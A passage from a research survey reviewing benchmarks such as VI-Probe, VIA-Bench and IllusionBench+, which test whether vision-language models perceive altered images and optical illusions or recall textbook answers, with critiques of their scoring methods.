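Artefacts are a greater concern for the probe, because its training pictures of five-legged mammals had gone through an extra round of editing. The probe could have learned to detect traces of that editing as well as the leg, which would make the encoder seem to have registered more than it did. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk in their own benchmark by generating the ordinary pictures with the same software as the altered ones.

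The question is harder to settle for erased parts. People rejected unnatural edits in *MissingBench-Verified*, but the study reports no human scores. An erased area could look like a part in shadow, which would make "hard to see" a plausible reply. A part's name can also fit something else in the picture. OWLv2 mistook the hole of a drinking fountain's bubbler for a drain hole that the researchers had removed, and a vision-language model could make the same mistake without any prior about drains.

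Counting questions can be ambiguous, since "How many legs does this parrot have?" could be about parrots in general. If models had been answering that general question, telling them to count what they saw should have fixed most of the errors. In CounterCount, this instruction closed only about a tenth of the gap between ordinary and altered pictures. A similar instruction in VLMBias raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

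Vo and colleagues also placed each original animal next to its altered copy and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. Although the question could only be about the pictures, the five models correctly answered "no" just 11.8% of the time. A tendency to answer "yes" may explain some of these errors, because the two animals in every pair had different numbers of legs.

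## Classical illusions: perception or recall

In VLMBias, models averaged 50.9% on optical illusions. Half of the pictures had been edited to reverse the true answer, so a model that recognised each figure and always gave the textbook answer would have scored about the same.

### Three figures and two ways to answer

The Müller-Lyer figure has two lines of equal length with fins at their ends. Fins that fold back over a line, like arrowheads, make it look shorter, and fins that open outwards make it look longer. In the Ebbinghaus figure, two circles of equal size are each surrounded by other circles, and the one with large neighbours looks smaller than the one with small neighbours. In the checker-shadow figure, a cylinder casts a shadow on a chequered board. A light square inside the shadow is exactly the same grey as a dark square outside it, but looks much lighter.

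The fins, the surrounding circles and the shadow are inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion. The targets are the lines, circles or squares that the viewer has to compare.

All three figures appear in textbooks and on countless web pages, usually with an explanation, so a model's training data probably included them. If the model answers that the two lines are equal, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised the figure and recalled that its lines are always equal. If it answers that one line looks longer, the fins may have affected its processing as they affect people's, or it may have recalled what people report. Priors about objects create a similar problem, since a model that says a dog in an image has four legs may have counted them or guessed. But with an illusion, the model can recall either of two well-known answers, how the figure looks to people or what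 its real measurements are.

### Illusion-illusions

One way to separate perception from recall is to show a model a picture that resembles a famous illusion but has no illusory effect. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew such counterparts for ten figures, including the three above. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, the lines have very different lengths. He replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He calls these pictures illusion-illusions because they seem deceptive only to a viewer who mistakes them for the famous figures. He also made simpler control images to check that a model could answer the basic question.

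Of the eight models Ullman tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini did best on the real illusions. They also treated most of the illusion-illusions as illusions, for example by answering that two plainly different lines were the same length. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the illusion-illusions this way. They even described some of the simple control images as illusions. The other five models did poorly on every kind of picture, so their errors are little evidence about recall.

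Ullman concludes that the leading models probably match a picture to similar ones from training. His results support this for the counterparts, where the true answer is obvious. We learn less from them about the real illusions, because he counted a reply as human-like whether it reported the illusory effect or explained that the effect was an illusion. The test was also small and included only models from 2024 or earlier.

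### VI-Probe

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* introduced VI-Probe, which applies the same idea on a larger scale. It covers 27 illusions: 11 of size or length, seven of colour or brightness and nine of orientation. Several are variants of one another, such as the horizontal and vertical forms of the Hering figure, in which straight lines look bowed. The main text gives the checker shadow as an example, but the full list in the appendix doesn't include it.

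A program draws each illusion in four main versions. In the original, the inducers are present and the targets are equal (or straight, or parallel). In the altered version, the inducers remain but the targets really differ, by one of ten amounts. The other two, the controls, show the equal targets and the differing targets without the inducers.

The researchers asked two opposite questions about every picture, such as "Are the two lines the same length?" and "Are the two lines different in length?" A model received credit only if it answered both correctly, so one that always answered "yes" would score zero. This matters most for small models such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gave the same reply to both questions 46.8% of the time.

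The table shows the percentage correct for nine of the 15 models. The last column is the illusion multiplier, R.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.24 | 8.97 | 93.45 | 30.38 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
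| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.69 | 26.17 | 88.97 | 45.10 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93 | 15.55 | 89.31 | 24.17 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.21 | 47.41 | 55.86 | 66.14 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 was right about 91.72% of the original illusions but only 4.45% of the altered ones, where it kept giving the answer that fits the famous figure. An average of the two scores doesn't show this gap. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48.09%, although Haiku did about equally well on the two kinds of picture.

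On control images without the inducers, GPT-5 scored 96.55% when the targets were equal and 52.24% when they differed. It therefore missed almost half of the real differences even when nothing in the picture suggested an illusion, either because it failed to see them or because it tends to answer "equal". Adding the inducers lowered its accuracy by a further 48 percentage points.

### The illusion multiplier

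The illusion multiplier compares the drop on the illusions with the drop on the controls:

R = |original − altered| ÷ |original control − altered control|

The published formula adds 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27 points on the illusions and by 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31 points on the controls. The ratio is 1.97, so changing the targets lowered accuracy almost twice as much when the inducers were present.

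The researchers use R to give each group of models its own explanation:

- GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash have values well above 1. In the researchers' view, the remembered answer overrides what these models see.
- Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 are close to 1, which the researchers interpret as a competition between perception and memory that neither wins.
- The Qwen models are all below 1. The researchers attribute their errors mainly to weak visual processing, since they do badly on altered controls too.
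- Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano have low values for another reason, as their scores on originals and altered illusions are nearly equal. The researchers think Haiku relies more on the picture than on memory, and describe GPT-5 Nano as limited by its vision.

The interpretation for GPT-5 is the best supported, because the model scored far lower on altered illusions than on the matched controls. The others are less well supported. Qwen3-VL-32B, at 0.96, is hardly different from Claude Opus 4.1, at 1.01, and they differ on the altered controls, where Qwen scored 24% and Claude 49%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low R partly because it got so few originals right that its score had little room to fall.

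R also doesn't show the direction of the change. In another test, on illusions of size, the older GPT-4o-mini scored 19.83% on originals and 66.94% on altered pictures, the reverse of GPT-5's pattern. Its R is still 1.15 because the formula uses absolute values. Anyone who saw only R would conclude that GPT-4o-mini was recalling the textbook answer.

High accuracy on altered pictures can also be misleading. On the Ebbinghaus figure, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 96% of the altered pictures, the best result of any model, but wrong about every original. A model that always answered "different" would score 100% on the altered pictures and zero on the originals. Haiku may have been subject to the illusion, or it may have had a tendency to call such circles different. The same tendency appeared more weakly in the controls, where it misjudged 36% of the equal circles.

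### Instructions, hints and missing lines

The researchers then prompted the models to judge only by what was visible, without using knowledge or expectations. On size illusions, this lowered GPT-5's score on original pictures from 98.35% to 14.05% and raised its score on altered ones from 1.98% to 65.95%. They conclude that GPT-5 can detect the differences when it does not rely on memory.

The figures don't establish that. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of picture and answers "equal" for 98% of both will score 98% on the originals and 2% on the altered pictures, for a total of 100. If it switches to "different" for most pictures, the first score falls and the second rises, but the total can't exceed 100. GPT-5's scores totalled 100.33 before the instruction and 80.00 after it. Its usual answer had changed, but there was no sign that it had become better at telling equal targets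 from different ones. On the controls, which had no inducers, its scores totalled about 160 without the instruction and 165 with it, so it could clearly tell many equal and different targets apart there.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the instruction. A model told to rely on direct visual perception may treat the question as being about how the figure looks. It would then answer that the equal lines in a Müller-Lyer figure differ in length, as a person describing the illusion would.

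The researchers also drew visual hints on the pictures, such as alignment marks or measuring grids, which should have made real differences easier to find. Across the 15 models, the hints raised accuracy on originals by an average of 6.2 points but lowered it on altered pictures by 6.9. The researchers suggest that the marks made the figures easier to recognise, and so made the models more likely to give the remembered answer.

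The most extreme test removed the targets and kept only the inducers. When asked whether the two black lines were equal in a picture that contained fins but no lines, GPT-5 answered every time that they were. It did the same for missing circles in the Ebbinghaus figure, but most of the other models, including all the Claude and Qwen models, did not give the "equal" answer there. GPT-5's answers are good evidence that the inducers alone can trigger the response, although the models had to reply "yes" or "no" and couldn't object that there were no lines. A model could also have taken the question to be about the equal gaps between the fins.

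Results also vary by illusion. Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly for 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer pictures and none of the altered Ebbinghaus pictures. But it answered correctly for only 32% of the altered Müller-Lyer controls, so the fins seem to have helped it. Scores for single illusions are less reliable than the averages because each appears to be based on only 11 originals, judging from the score values.

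The results for different degrees of change are hard to interpret. According to the paper, GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5% at every level, while its accuracy on altered controls fell from 70% to 25% as the change became stronger. A larger change should be easier to see, and the paper doesn't explain why accuracy fell. It also describes the gap between the two curves as constant at about 62 points, which can't be right if one stays flat and the other falls by 45 points. The averages in the table are therefore better evidence than these curves.

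### The instruction ladder

The questions in VI-Probe are about what is true of a figure. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) also asked how the figure looks. He drew 25 illusions from scratch, varying their colours, sizes and positions so that no picture would match one from training. In October 2026, he tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without thinking (reasoning before the answer).

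Each illusion has three versions. The normal version is the familiar figure. In the reversed version, the inducers favour the other answer. For example, if the fins make the top line look longer in the normal version, they make the bottom line look longer in the reversed one. The control has no inducers. Each version has four drawings, for a total of 300 pictures.

Watanabe asked about every picture at eight steps, which he calls an instruction ladder. For the Müller-Lyer figure they are:

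| Step | What the model is told or asked |
|---|---|
| False fact | The bottom line is slightly longer. Even so, which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | It should not be fooled by appearances. |
| Physical fact | Which line is actually longer? |
| Illusion | The picture is an illusion. |
| Kind | It is an illusion of length. |
| Name | It is the Müller-Lyer illusion. |
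| Truth | The lines are the same length. Even so, which looks longer? |

Every step except the physical fact is about appearance. With three wordings of each step and 16 repetitions, each setting produced 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers, for a total of 460,800 across the four settings.

### How the measure D works

Counting answers that match the illusion isn't enough, because a model may simply prefer one option. For the 13 illusions where the model has to choose a side, Watanabe therefore uses the measure

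D = answers naming the illusion side ÷ all answers naming either side,

taken over the normal and reversed pictures together. It leaves out the answer "same".

Suppose Watanabe asks a model 100 times about each version, and it always answers "top". The top line should look longer in the normal pictures and the bottom line in the reversed ones, so only the 100 answers about the normal pictures match the illusion. D is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5, which is also what random choices would give. A model whose answers always follow the fins gets 1, and one whose answers always go against them gets 0.

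The other 12 illusions have yes/no questions, such as whether the lines look parallel. For these, Watanabe subtracts the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. A model that gives illusion answers equally often on both sets of images scores zero.

### Facts and appearances

The table shows the main results for the four settings. An illusion counts as stimulus-driven if the answers reliably followed the inducers or if they were reliably more common on the illusion images than on the controls.

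| Setting | Illusion answers, asked for the fact | Illusion answers, told the truth but asked how it looks | Stimulus-driven illusions after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 16 of 25 |

The illusion answers almost disappeared when Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, but they returned when he asked which looked longer. Telling the model that the picture was an illusion, what kind it was, what it was called or what the true answer was made no difference to its answers to the second question. Only the warning reduced the illusion answers. Similarly, a person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees one as longer.

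Haiku without thinking shows why D is necessary. It gave the illusion answer 71% of the time after being told the truth, but its D was 0.55, so when it named a side, its choice hardly depended on which way the inducers pointed. Sonnet with thinking had a D of 0.81 at the neutral step and 0.85 after being told the truth. On the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and checker-shadow figures, Sonnet's D after being told the truth was 1.00 both with and without thinking.

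A high D still doesn't prove that a model sees the effect. A model could recognise the Müller-Lyer figure, notice which line has the outward-opening fins, and apply the rule that such a line looks longer. Reversing the fins would then reverse its answer. Watanabe accepts that his data can't distinguish this from a human-like effect. Sonnet's result on the Ponzo figure, where converging lines make one target look larger, slightly complicates the idea that it follows such rules, because that figure is also famous but Sonnet's D was about 0.5. Sonnet may have learned the rule but have trouble applying it to the drawing, or the drawing may not produce the effect in the model.

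At the false-fact step, Watanabe told the models that the side opposite the illusion was larger. On the illusion images, answers that named a side still mostly followed the illusion, with D between 0.81 and 0.87. On the controls, Sonnet chose the side named in the false statement 84% of the time, so it usually followed the statement when the picture didn't suggest a different answer. Haiku without thinking chose the other side on 69% of the controls, apparently because it treated "even so" as signaling a contrast. Its high D at this step may therefore come from the wording, because on the illusion images the side not named in the statement was always the illusion side.

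### What thinking changed

Thinking made the answers follow the inducers more closely, especially for Haiku, whose D at the neutral step rose from 0.54 to 0.79. It also made the warning more effective, but it did not remove the illusion answers when the question was about appearance.

When allowed to think, Haiku did so in 99% of cases and Sonnet in 31%. Among Sonnet's answers at the neutral step, D was 0.93 with thinking and 0.88 without. But Sonnet chose when to think, so the two groups may contain different kinds of pictures, and thinking may not have caused the difference.

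Thinking could improve D by helping a model examine the picture or by giving it time to recall the figure. In a check before the main test, the models' thinking summaries included the name of the illusion and its typical answer before the models replied. This suggests recall for at least some pictures, although the summaries may leave out much of the thinking.

### Five figures that drew the illusion answer without the illusion

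For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer about the control images too:

- **Fraser spiral.** Circles made of twisted cords look like a spiral. The models called the figure a spiral even when Watanabe had removed the twist.
- **Kanizsa triangle.** Notched discs suggest a triangle that nobody has drawn. With the notches facing outwards, the models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of cases.
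- **Pinna-Brelstaff rings.** Rings of small tilted shapes seem to turn when the viewer moves. The models reported movement without the light and dark edges that cause it.
- **Ouchi pattern.** A patterned disc seems to drift against its background. The models reported this even when both had the same orientation.
- **Rotating snakes.** Coiled bands of colour seem to rotate. The models also reported rotation in 92–100% of cases for a colour order that people don't see moving.

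Like Ullman's illusion-illusions, these controls show that models released two years later can still answer from the shape of a figure. The Kanizsa result is slightly less clear, because three discs at the corners of a triangle could justify a "yes" without any illusion. On the rotating snakes, Sonnet with thinking also named the direction of rotation that the colours predict, with a D of 0.99 at the neutral step, while Haiku gave the same direction every time. Sonnet therefore used the details of the picture to choose a direction, even though it reported movement where there should have been none.

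Watanabe collected no human answers, so the expected direction of each illusion comes from earlier research, and some of his drawings may affect people less than the standard figures do. He also tested only two models, both from Anthropic.

### Why the two studies are compatible

The two studies seem to disagree. In VI-Probe, GPT-5 misses real differences because it recites the textbook answer. In Watanabe's test, Claude models report the illusion when asked about appearance and give the true answer when asked for the fact. They also detect real differences of 10%, with three of the four settings correct on 99–100% of them and Haiku without thinking correct on about 77%.

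Those real differences appeared only in control images, though. The table shows which combinations each study tested.

| Picture | VI-Probe | Instruction ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Inducers, equal targets | Yes | Yes |
| Inducers, different targets | Yes | No |
| No inducers, equal targets | Yes | Yes |
| No inducers, different targets | Yes | Yes, 10% differences for 11 illusions |

GPT-5 failed on the combination that the ladder leaves out, but scored 91.72% on the same combination in VI-Probe. In every Müller-Lyer picture with fins that Watanabe drew, the lines were equal, so a model that had memorised "the lines are the same length" would have answered the factual question perfectly without comparing them.

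Good results on the controls don't show that a model can judge pictures with inducers correctly either. In VI-Probe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly for about 94% of the altered Müller-Lyer controls but only 1% of the altered pictures with fins. Sonnet 5.5 is newer and may no longer have this weakness, but its near-perfect scores on differences without inducers can't confirm that.

A suitable test would show a model Müller-Lyer figures in which one line is 10% longer but the fins make the other look longer, and ask which line is actually longer. A model that recalls the textbook answer would say "same", one that compares the lines accurately would name the longer line, and one misled by the fins would name the shorter. Watanabe's published program for drawing his figures allows such changes.

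### The DataCV 2026 challenge

The DataCV Workshop (2026) ran a competition on this problem at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. In the first task, based on VI-Probe, teams had to make a model answer yes/no questions about classic illusions without training it. They could change the prompt, process the picture or give the model tools. According to one team, the rules excluded programs that measure the picture and calculate the answer. The second task used multiple-choice questions from VIA-Bench, Hou and colleagues' collection of illusions and anomalies.

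The test set for the first task had 630 pictures, and the score was the average of a model's accuracy on the original pictures and on the altered ones. A model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50%.

The highest reported score is 90.48%, from Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*. Their system was right about 98.57% of the originals and 82.38% of the altered pictures. It has four steps:

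1. A program sorts the question into one of seven types by looking for words such as "straight", "length" or "color".
2. It processes the picture with a method for that type. For circles, it cuts out the two targets, mirrors one and lays it over the other, so that a difference in size appears as a ring around the edge. For colours, it removes the surroundings and places samples side by side on grey.
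3. A prompt for that type explains what to look for in the processed picture.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 answers five times, and the majority wins.

An early version with simpler processing and prompts scored 56.67%. Better processing, including reference lines and highlighted targets, raised this to 73.10%, and adding the final prompts and voting raised it to 90.48%. In a separate check on a small sample, voting over five answers was 3.4 points more accurate than using a single answer. If the full test is similar, most of the second gain came from the prompts.

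It is unclear how this score relates to the official ranking. Zha and colleagues report coming second, 0.47 percentage points behind the winner. *Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a second place, but the ranking it gives has a winning score of 71.67% and no entry near 90%. Neither paper explains the discrepancy.

Guo and colleagues changed only the prompt. They told the model not to estimate lengths, angles or other quantities, to separate the targets from the background, and to consider the opposite answer before deciding. This approach scored 69.05% overall, with 70.48% on originals and 67.62% on altered pictures. The small gap between those two scores is more notable than the total. Another entry had the best score on originals, 83.33%, but only 34.76% on altered pictures, much like the models in VI-Probe. The paper doesn't test the three instructions separately,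 so it can't show which of them helped.

### Tools for drawing, cropping and comparison

Wang and Wang (2026) won the first task with the system described in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*. It lets a Gemini Flash model draw lines and shapes on a picture, crop it and place two crops side by side. Each action creates a new picture and keeps the earlier ones, so the model can return to any of them. The model can take up to ten rounds before it answers. The paper gives no accuracy figure, but Guo and colleagues' ranking lists the system at 61.90% on altered pictures and 81.43% on originals.

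Without the tools, the models that Wang and Wang tested were nearly perfect on the original pictures but well below chance on the altered ones. Wang and Wang suggest that almost every apparent illusion in the training data is genuine, so a model rarely learns that a picture can look like an illusion without being one. They did not examine any training data, but this would also explain the results of VI-Probe and Ullman's test.

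The tools didn't always solve the problem. For questions about the Hering figure, the model is prompted to draw a straight line beside the target and crop the area around both. The model usually put the line in the right place, and the crop then showed the target curving away from it. Even so, the model often gave the remembered answer, that the target was straight.

This fits VI-Probe's finding that grids and alignment marks lowered accuracy on altered pictures. Zha and colleagues had more success with reference lines, perhaps because their prompts explained how to interpret the lines and because they also removed the inducers from some figures. Two red lines on a plain grid give a model fewer cues to recall the Hering figure.

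Further errors came from image compression, which can leave a thin grey fringe where two colours meet. The model sometimes mistook this fringe for a real boundary.

### How far the remedies depend on the type of illusion

All three systems adapt their instructions to the type of question, but Zha and colleagues' system depends on the type most. Its sorting program made no errors on the competition's standard questions, which always use the same wording. But Watanabe's question "Which line looks longer?" contains none of the keywords for length, so the system would fall back on a general method. The processing is just as specific. For example, it finds orange circles by looking for pixels within a fixed range of red, green and blue, so it would miss a blue circle.

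For Müller-Lyer figures, the system leaves most pictures unchanged and relies on the prompt. The prompt names the illusion, states which line appears longer, and tells the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference is "truly dramatic". That may suit the differences in this test set, but it could make the model miss a real difference of 10%. Ullman found that calling a picture an illusion made models more likely to report one where there was none, so such a prompt is risky when nobody knows whether the picture is a genuine illusion.

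Zha and colleagues compared their system with general methods on a small sample of the test pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% without help and 74.51% when a program applied the same contrast and sharpness improvements to every picture. The full system scored 98.41%. On these figures, about a third of the improvement came from processing that requires no knowledge of the illusion.

The comparison is rough. Zha and colleagues report a sample of 63 pictures, but the scores for the general methods are all multiples of 1/51, so they may cover fewer pictures than the score for the full system. The sample also seems easier than the whole test, since the early version of the system scored 77.77% on the sample and 56.67% on the whole test.

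Wang and Wang's instructions are more flexible. Their prompt also sorts questions into seven types, but it describes a procedure for the model to apply, such as cropping around the place where two regions meet. They developed the prompt on pictures with colour bands stacked in one direction and report that it worked equally well when the test set contained bands stacked in the other, which shows that the method can handle a new arrangement of a known illusion. None of the three teams reports a result for a type of illusion that its instructions don't cover.

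The way Zha and colleagues developed their methods might reduce this dependence. They showed three models examples of each illusion, asked them to propose ways of weakening it, and had one of the three, Claude Opus, combine the proposals. About 60% of the final methods came directly from these suggestions, and people refined or combined the rest using 90 labelled pictures. A system could in principle generate such a proposal for each unfamiliar figure. But Zha and colleagues told the models which illusion the examples showed, and people checked whether each proposal worked.

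## Broad illusion collections and what their scores measure

Because models may have memorised the classical illusions, researchers also collect other kinds of misleading pictures. Photographs have the same kinds of shadows, clutter and perspective as users' own pictures. Each Ishihara plate hides a particular number, so a model can't answer just by recognising the type of picture. Impossible figures, such as the Penrose triangle, test whether a model detects that the parts don't fit together, and ambiguous figures test whether it identifies a second interpretation.

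These pictures reduce the role of memory but don't remove it. In a transcript from Hou and colleagues, a model shown an Ishihara plate outputs that "the correct answer for this type of plate is often 25" and selects 25.

Broad collections also usually lack matched controls. A program can draw a Müller-Lyer figure with and without its fins, as VI-Probe does, but a photograph from the web has no matching version without the illusion. If a model describes the man with the enormous beer can as drinking from it, the error may come from the perspective in that photograph or from poor depth estimation in all photographs.

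*CDH-Bench* pairs anomalous pictures with ordinary ones, which helps separate errors caused by the anomalies from generally poor vision. GPT-5.4 answered 63.67% of yes/no questions correctly on the anomalous pictures and 93.33% on the ordinary ones, so the anomalies account for most of its errors. The measured effect of an anomaly also depends on the question format. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.33% on the anomalous pictures and 87.67% on the ordinary ones with yes/no questions, but 81.67% and 89.00% with multiple-choice questions.

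### Where models fall short on VIA-Bench

VIA-Bench has 1,004 multiple-choice questions. Hou and colleagues took the images from specialised websites and existing datasets, and wrote incorrect options that match common expectations. A second annotator checked every answer. Each model answered the whole set five times.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the benchmark's two scoring methods. The numbers of questions follow from the published percentages.

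| Category | Questions | People | Gemini 3 Pro | o3 | GPT-4 Turbo, no images | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual anomalies | 239 | 87.5 | 44.0 | 22.0 | 2.9 | 28.5 |
| Colour | 201 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 51.8 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| General illusions | 129 | 91.5 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 24.8 | 32.6 |
| Gestalt | 117 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| Motion | 156 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 90.5 | 88.0 | 32.7 |
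| Geometric and spatial | 162 | 98.8 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 61.1 | 29.6 |
| Average of categories | | 93.3 | 69.2 | 60.2 | 39.6 | 29.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, trails people by 43 percentage points on anomalies, which are mostly hands and feet with extra or missing fingers or toes. It trails them by 30 points on colour, 27 on general illusions, and at most 16 in every other category. The average gives every category equal weight, although there are twice as many questions about anomalies as about Gestalt illusions. If every question counted equally, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 66%.

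These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the best models of late 2026.

### How a model without images scores 88%

A typical question in the motion category is "Is the image moving or pulsing?" Every picture in the benchmark is still, so a model can answer correctly without using the image. Hou and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by randomly reversing the wording of yes/no questions, so that "yes" and "no" are right about equally often. But a text-only model can answer either wording correctly by treating every picture as still.

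Hou and colleagues tested 23 model settings with images, and 12 scored below 50% on motion. GPT-4o scored 20.1%, and InternVL3.5-38B scored 4.5% without thinking. Both scored below random choice, which got 32.7%, so they must have systematically favoured a wrong option. They probably recognised a motion illusion and gave the usual answer, that the picture seems to move. The Claude models in Watanabe's test gave that answer even for a version of the rotating snakes that people don't see moving.

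A model can answer the questions in the motion category without examining the pattern closely. It scores well if it follows the expectation that pictures don't move, and badly if it follows the expectation that pictures of this kind seem to move, even though the second answer fairly describes what people see. The category therefore mostly measures whether a model treats the question as one about fact or appearance. Hou and colleagues traced one model's gain on motion to the assumption that images are static, rather than to better analysis of the picture.

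The motion category affects the ranking. Without it, o3's average would fall from 60.2% to 54.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's would rise from 55.0% to 56.7%, moving Gemini from sixth place to second. GPT-4 Turbo's average without images would fall from 39.6% to 29.9%, close to the 28.4% for random choice on the remaining five categories.

Expectations also help models answer questions about geometric and spatial illusions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.1% on these without seeing the images. A question about whether a figure could exist in three dimensions, for example, is probably about one that couldn't. The model o4-mini scored 97.2% in this category, almost as high as people, but some of that success may come from the wording of the questions.

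The usual answer is wrong for anomalies. A model that always relied on common sense would say that pictures don't move and that hands have five fingers, so it would score well on motion and badly on anomalies. Its average score could be close to that of a model with mediocre vision in every category.

### "Not Sure" and the two scoring methods

Hou and colleagues added the "Not Sure" option to gauge uncertainty and overconfidence, but it is never correct, so choosing it lowers accuracy as much as any other error. GPT-5-chat scored between 0% and 3% on anomalies, far below chance. These scores don't show whether it answered five fingers or "Not Sure" nearly every time, though a user would much prefer "Not Sure".

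The two scoring methods can also give different scores. Match uses a program to search the reply for the letter of an option, while Judge uses GPT-4.1-mini to decide which option the model chose. They give nearly the same scores for most models, but on motion Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.87% with Match and 99.36% with Judge. Its overall average is 64.8% with Match and 73.7% with Judge, so it trails people by 29 or 20 points, depending on the method.

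The search program may cause part of the problem. If it can't find an answer in the requested format, it accepts any single letter from A to D. It also appears to treat upper and lower case alike, since it looks for "answer" although the requested format begins with "Answer". If so, it would read the word "a" in "This is a still image" as option A.

Another weakness is that the judge is instructed to convert "I'm not sure" to option D, but its prompt doesn't include the question's options. Hou and colleagues say they shuffled the options. If "Not Sure" moved with the others, an unsure reply could be marked correct whenever D was the right answer.

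### What IllusionBench+ adds

IllusionBench+, from Zhang and colleagues, has 5,548 questions and a reference description of each image. The table compares GPT-4o, the best of 12 models from 2024 or earlier, with people. All scores are percentages.

| Images | True/false: GPT-4o | True/false: people | Multiple choice: GPT-4o | Multiple choice: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic illusions | 76.5 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 93.3 |
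| Real scenes with an illusion | 80.8 | 90.0 | 76.2 | 87.1 |
| No illusion | 85.3 | 97.9 | 82.6 | 92.8 |
| Ishihara plates | 76.9 | 100.0 | 75.6 | 100.0 |
| Traps | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 91.7 |
| All | 80.6 | 92.3 | 76.8 | 89.8 |

GPT-4o did worse on photographs with an illusion than on images without one, but some of that drop may come from harder scenes, because the two groups aren't matched. They show different subjects, and annotators rated 229 of the 245 images without an illusion as easy, compared with 111 of the 597 photographs with one. People also did better on the images without an illusion.

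GPT-4o had a low true/false score on the traps, which are altered versions of classic illusions. It may have recited the familiar answers, but the labels could also have lowered its score. Zhang and colleagues label the traps as containing an illusion, so a model that correctly detects that the usual effect is absent could lose a point for answering that there is no illusion. Four open models that answered "True" to nearly everything scored 52.6% on the traps, slightly more than GPT-4o.

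Other results for the small groups are also unreliable. Ten of the 12 models have identical multiple-choice scores on Ishihara plates and traps, so one column probably contains copied values. The human scores come from two people and a proportional sample of 200 images, which would include only about four traps and five plates.

IllusionBench+ covers both perception and explanation, but its accuracy scores combine them. For the beer-can photograph, one question is what the man is wearing and another is what causes the illusion. A model could answer the first without understanding the perspective.

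The description task better separates describing an image's content from identifying and explaining the illusion. A language model compares each description with the reference and gives it 0 to 2 points. GPT-4o averaged 1.29 for content and 0.95 for the illusion, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.03 and 1.11, so a model can score higher than another on content but lower on the illusion.

Zhang and colleagues also asked models to explain the illusion before describing the image. This improved the content descriptions of all four commercial models but only three of the eight open ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions scored 34% higher than without the extra step when its explanation was moderately accurate, but 8% lower when the explanation was poor, perhaps because the model built its description on the mistake.

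### Illusions in unedited photographs

*Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduced IllusionReasoning, a collection of 650 unedited photographs with more than 3,000 questions. The researchers started with pictures whose online descriptions gave both the mistaken impression and the truth. Three annotators then recorded their first impressions, and the researchers kept only the pictures that misled the annotators in the same way.

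The benchmark separates three abilities:

- **Detection:** yes/no questions about whether an object or attribute is present. One picture shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, and the model has to judge whether there is a real convertible in the scene.
- **Description:** open questions about the content of the picture.
- **Reasoning:** questions about why the illusion arises, after the researchers have told the model both what is there and what people think they see.

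The third type tests whether the model can explain an illusion without having to discover it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with thinking off and on.

| Model | Detection: off / on | Description: off / on | Reasoning: off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3 / 67.8 | 54.9 / 56.3 | 65.6 / 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5 / 68.2 | 51.5 / 54.3 | 62.7 / 66.9 |
| Seed-2.0 | 58.5 / 62.9 | 56.7 / 59.3 | 50.9 / 60.3 |
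| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0 / 64.7 | 45.5 / 48.0 | 57.3 / 61.8 |

Detection has some of the highest scores, but guessing would get about 50% of these questions right, so the models are only modestly successful at finding real objects in these scenes.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking helps with explanations but has unstable effects on perception. Their figures support the claim about perception only for detection, where the three Qwen models got worse with thinking and the other four improved. Description scores rose slightly for all seven. They also report that models did better without thinking when choosing two of five possible causes, but this was true only of the four open models.

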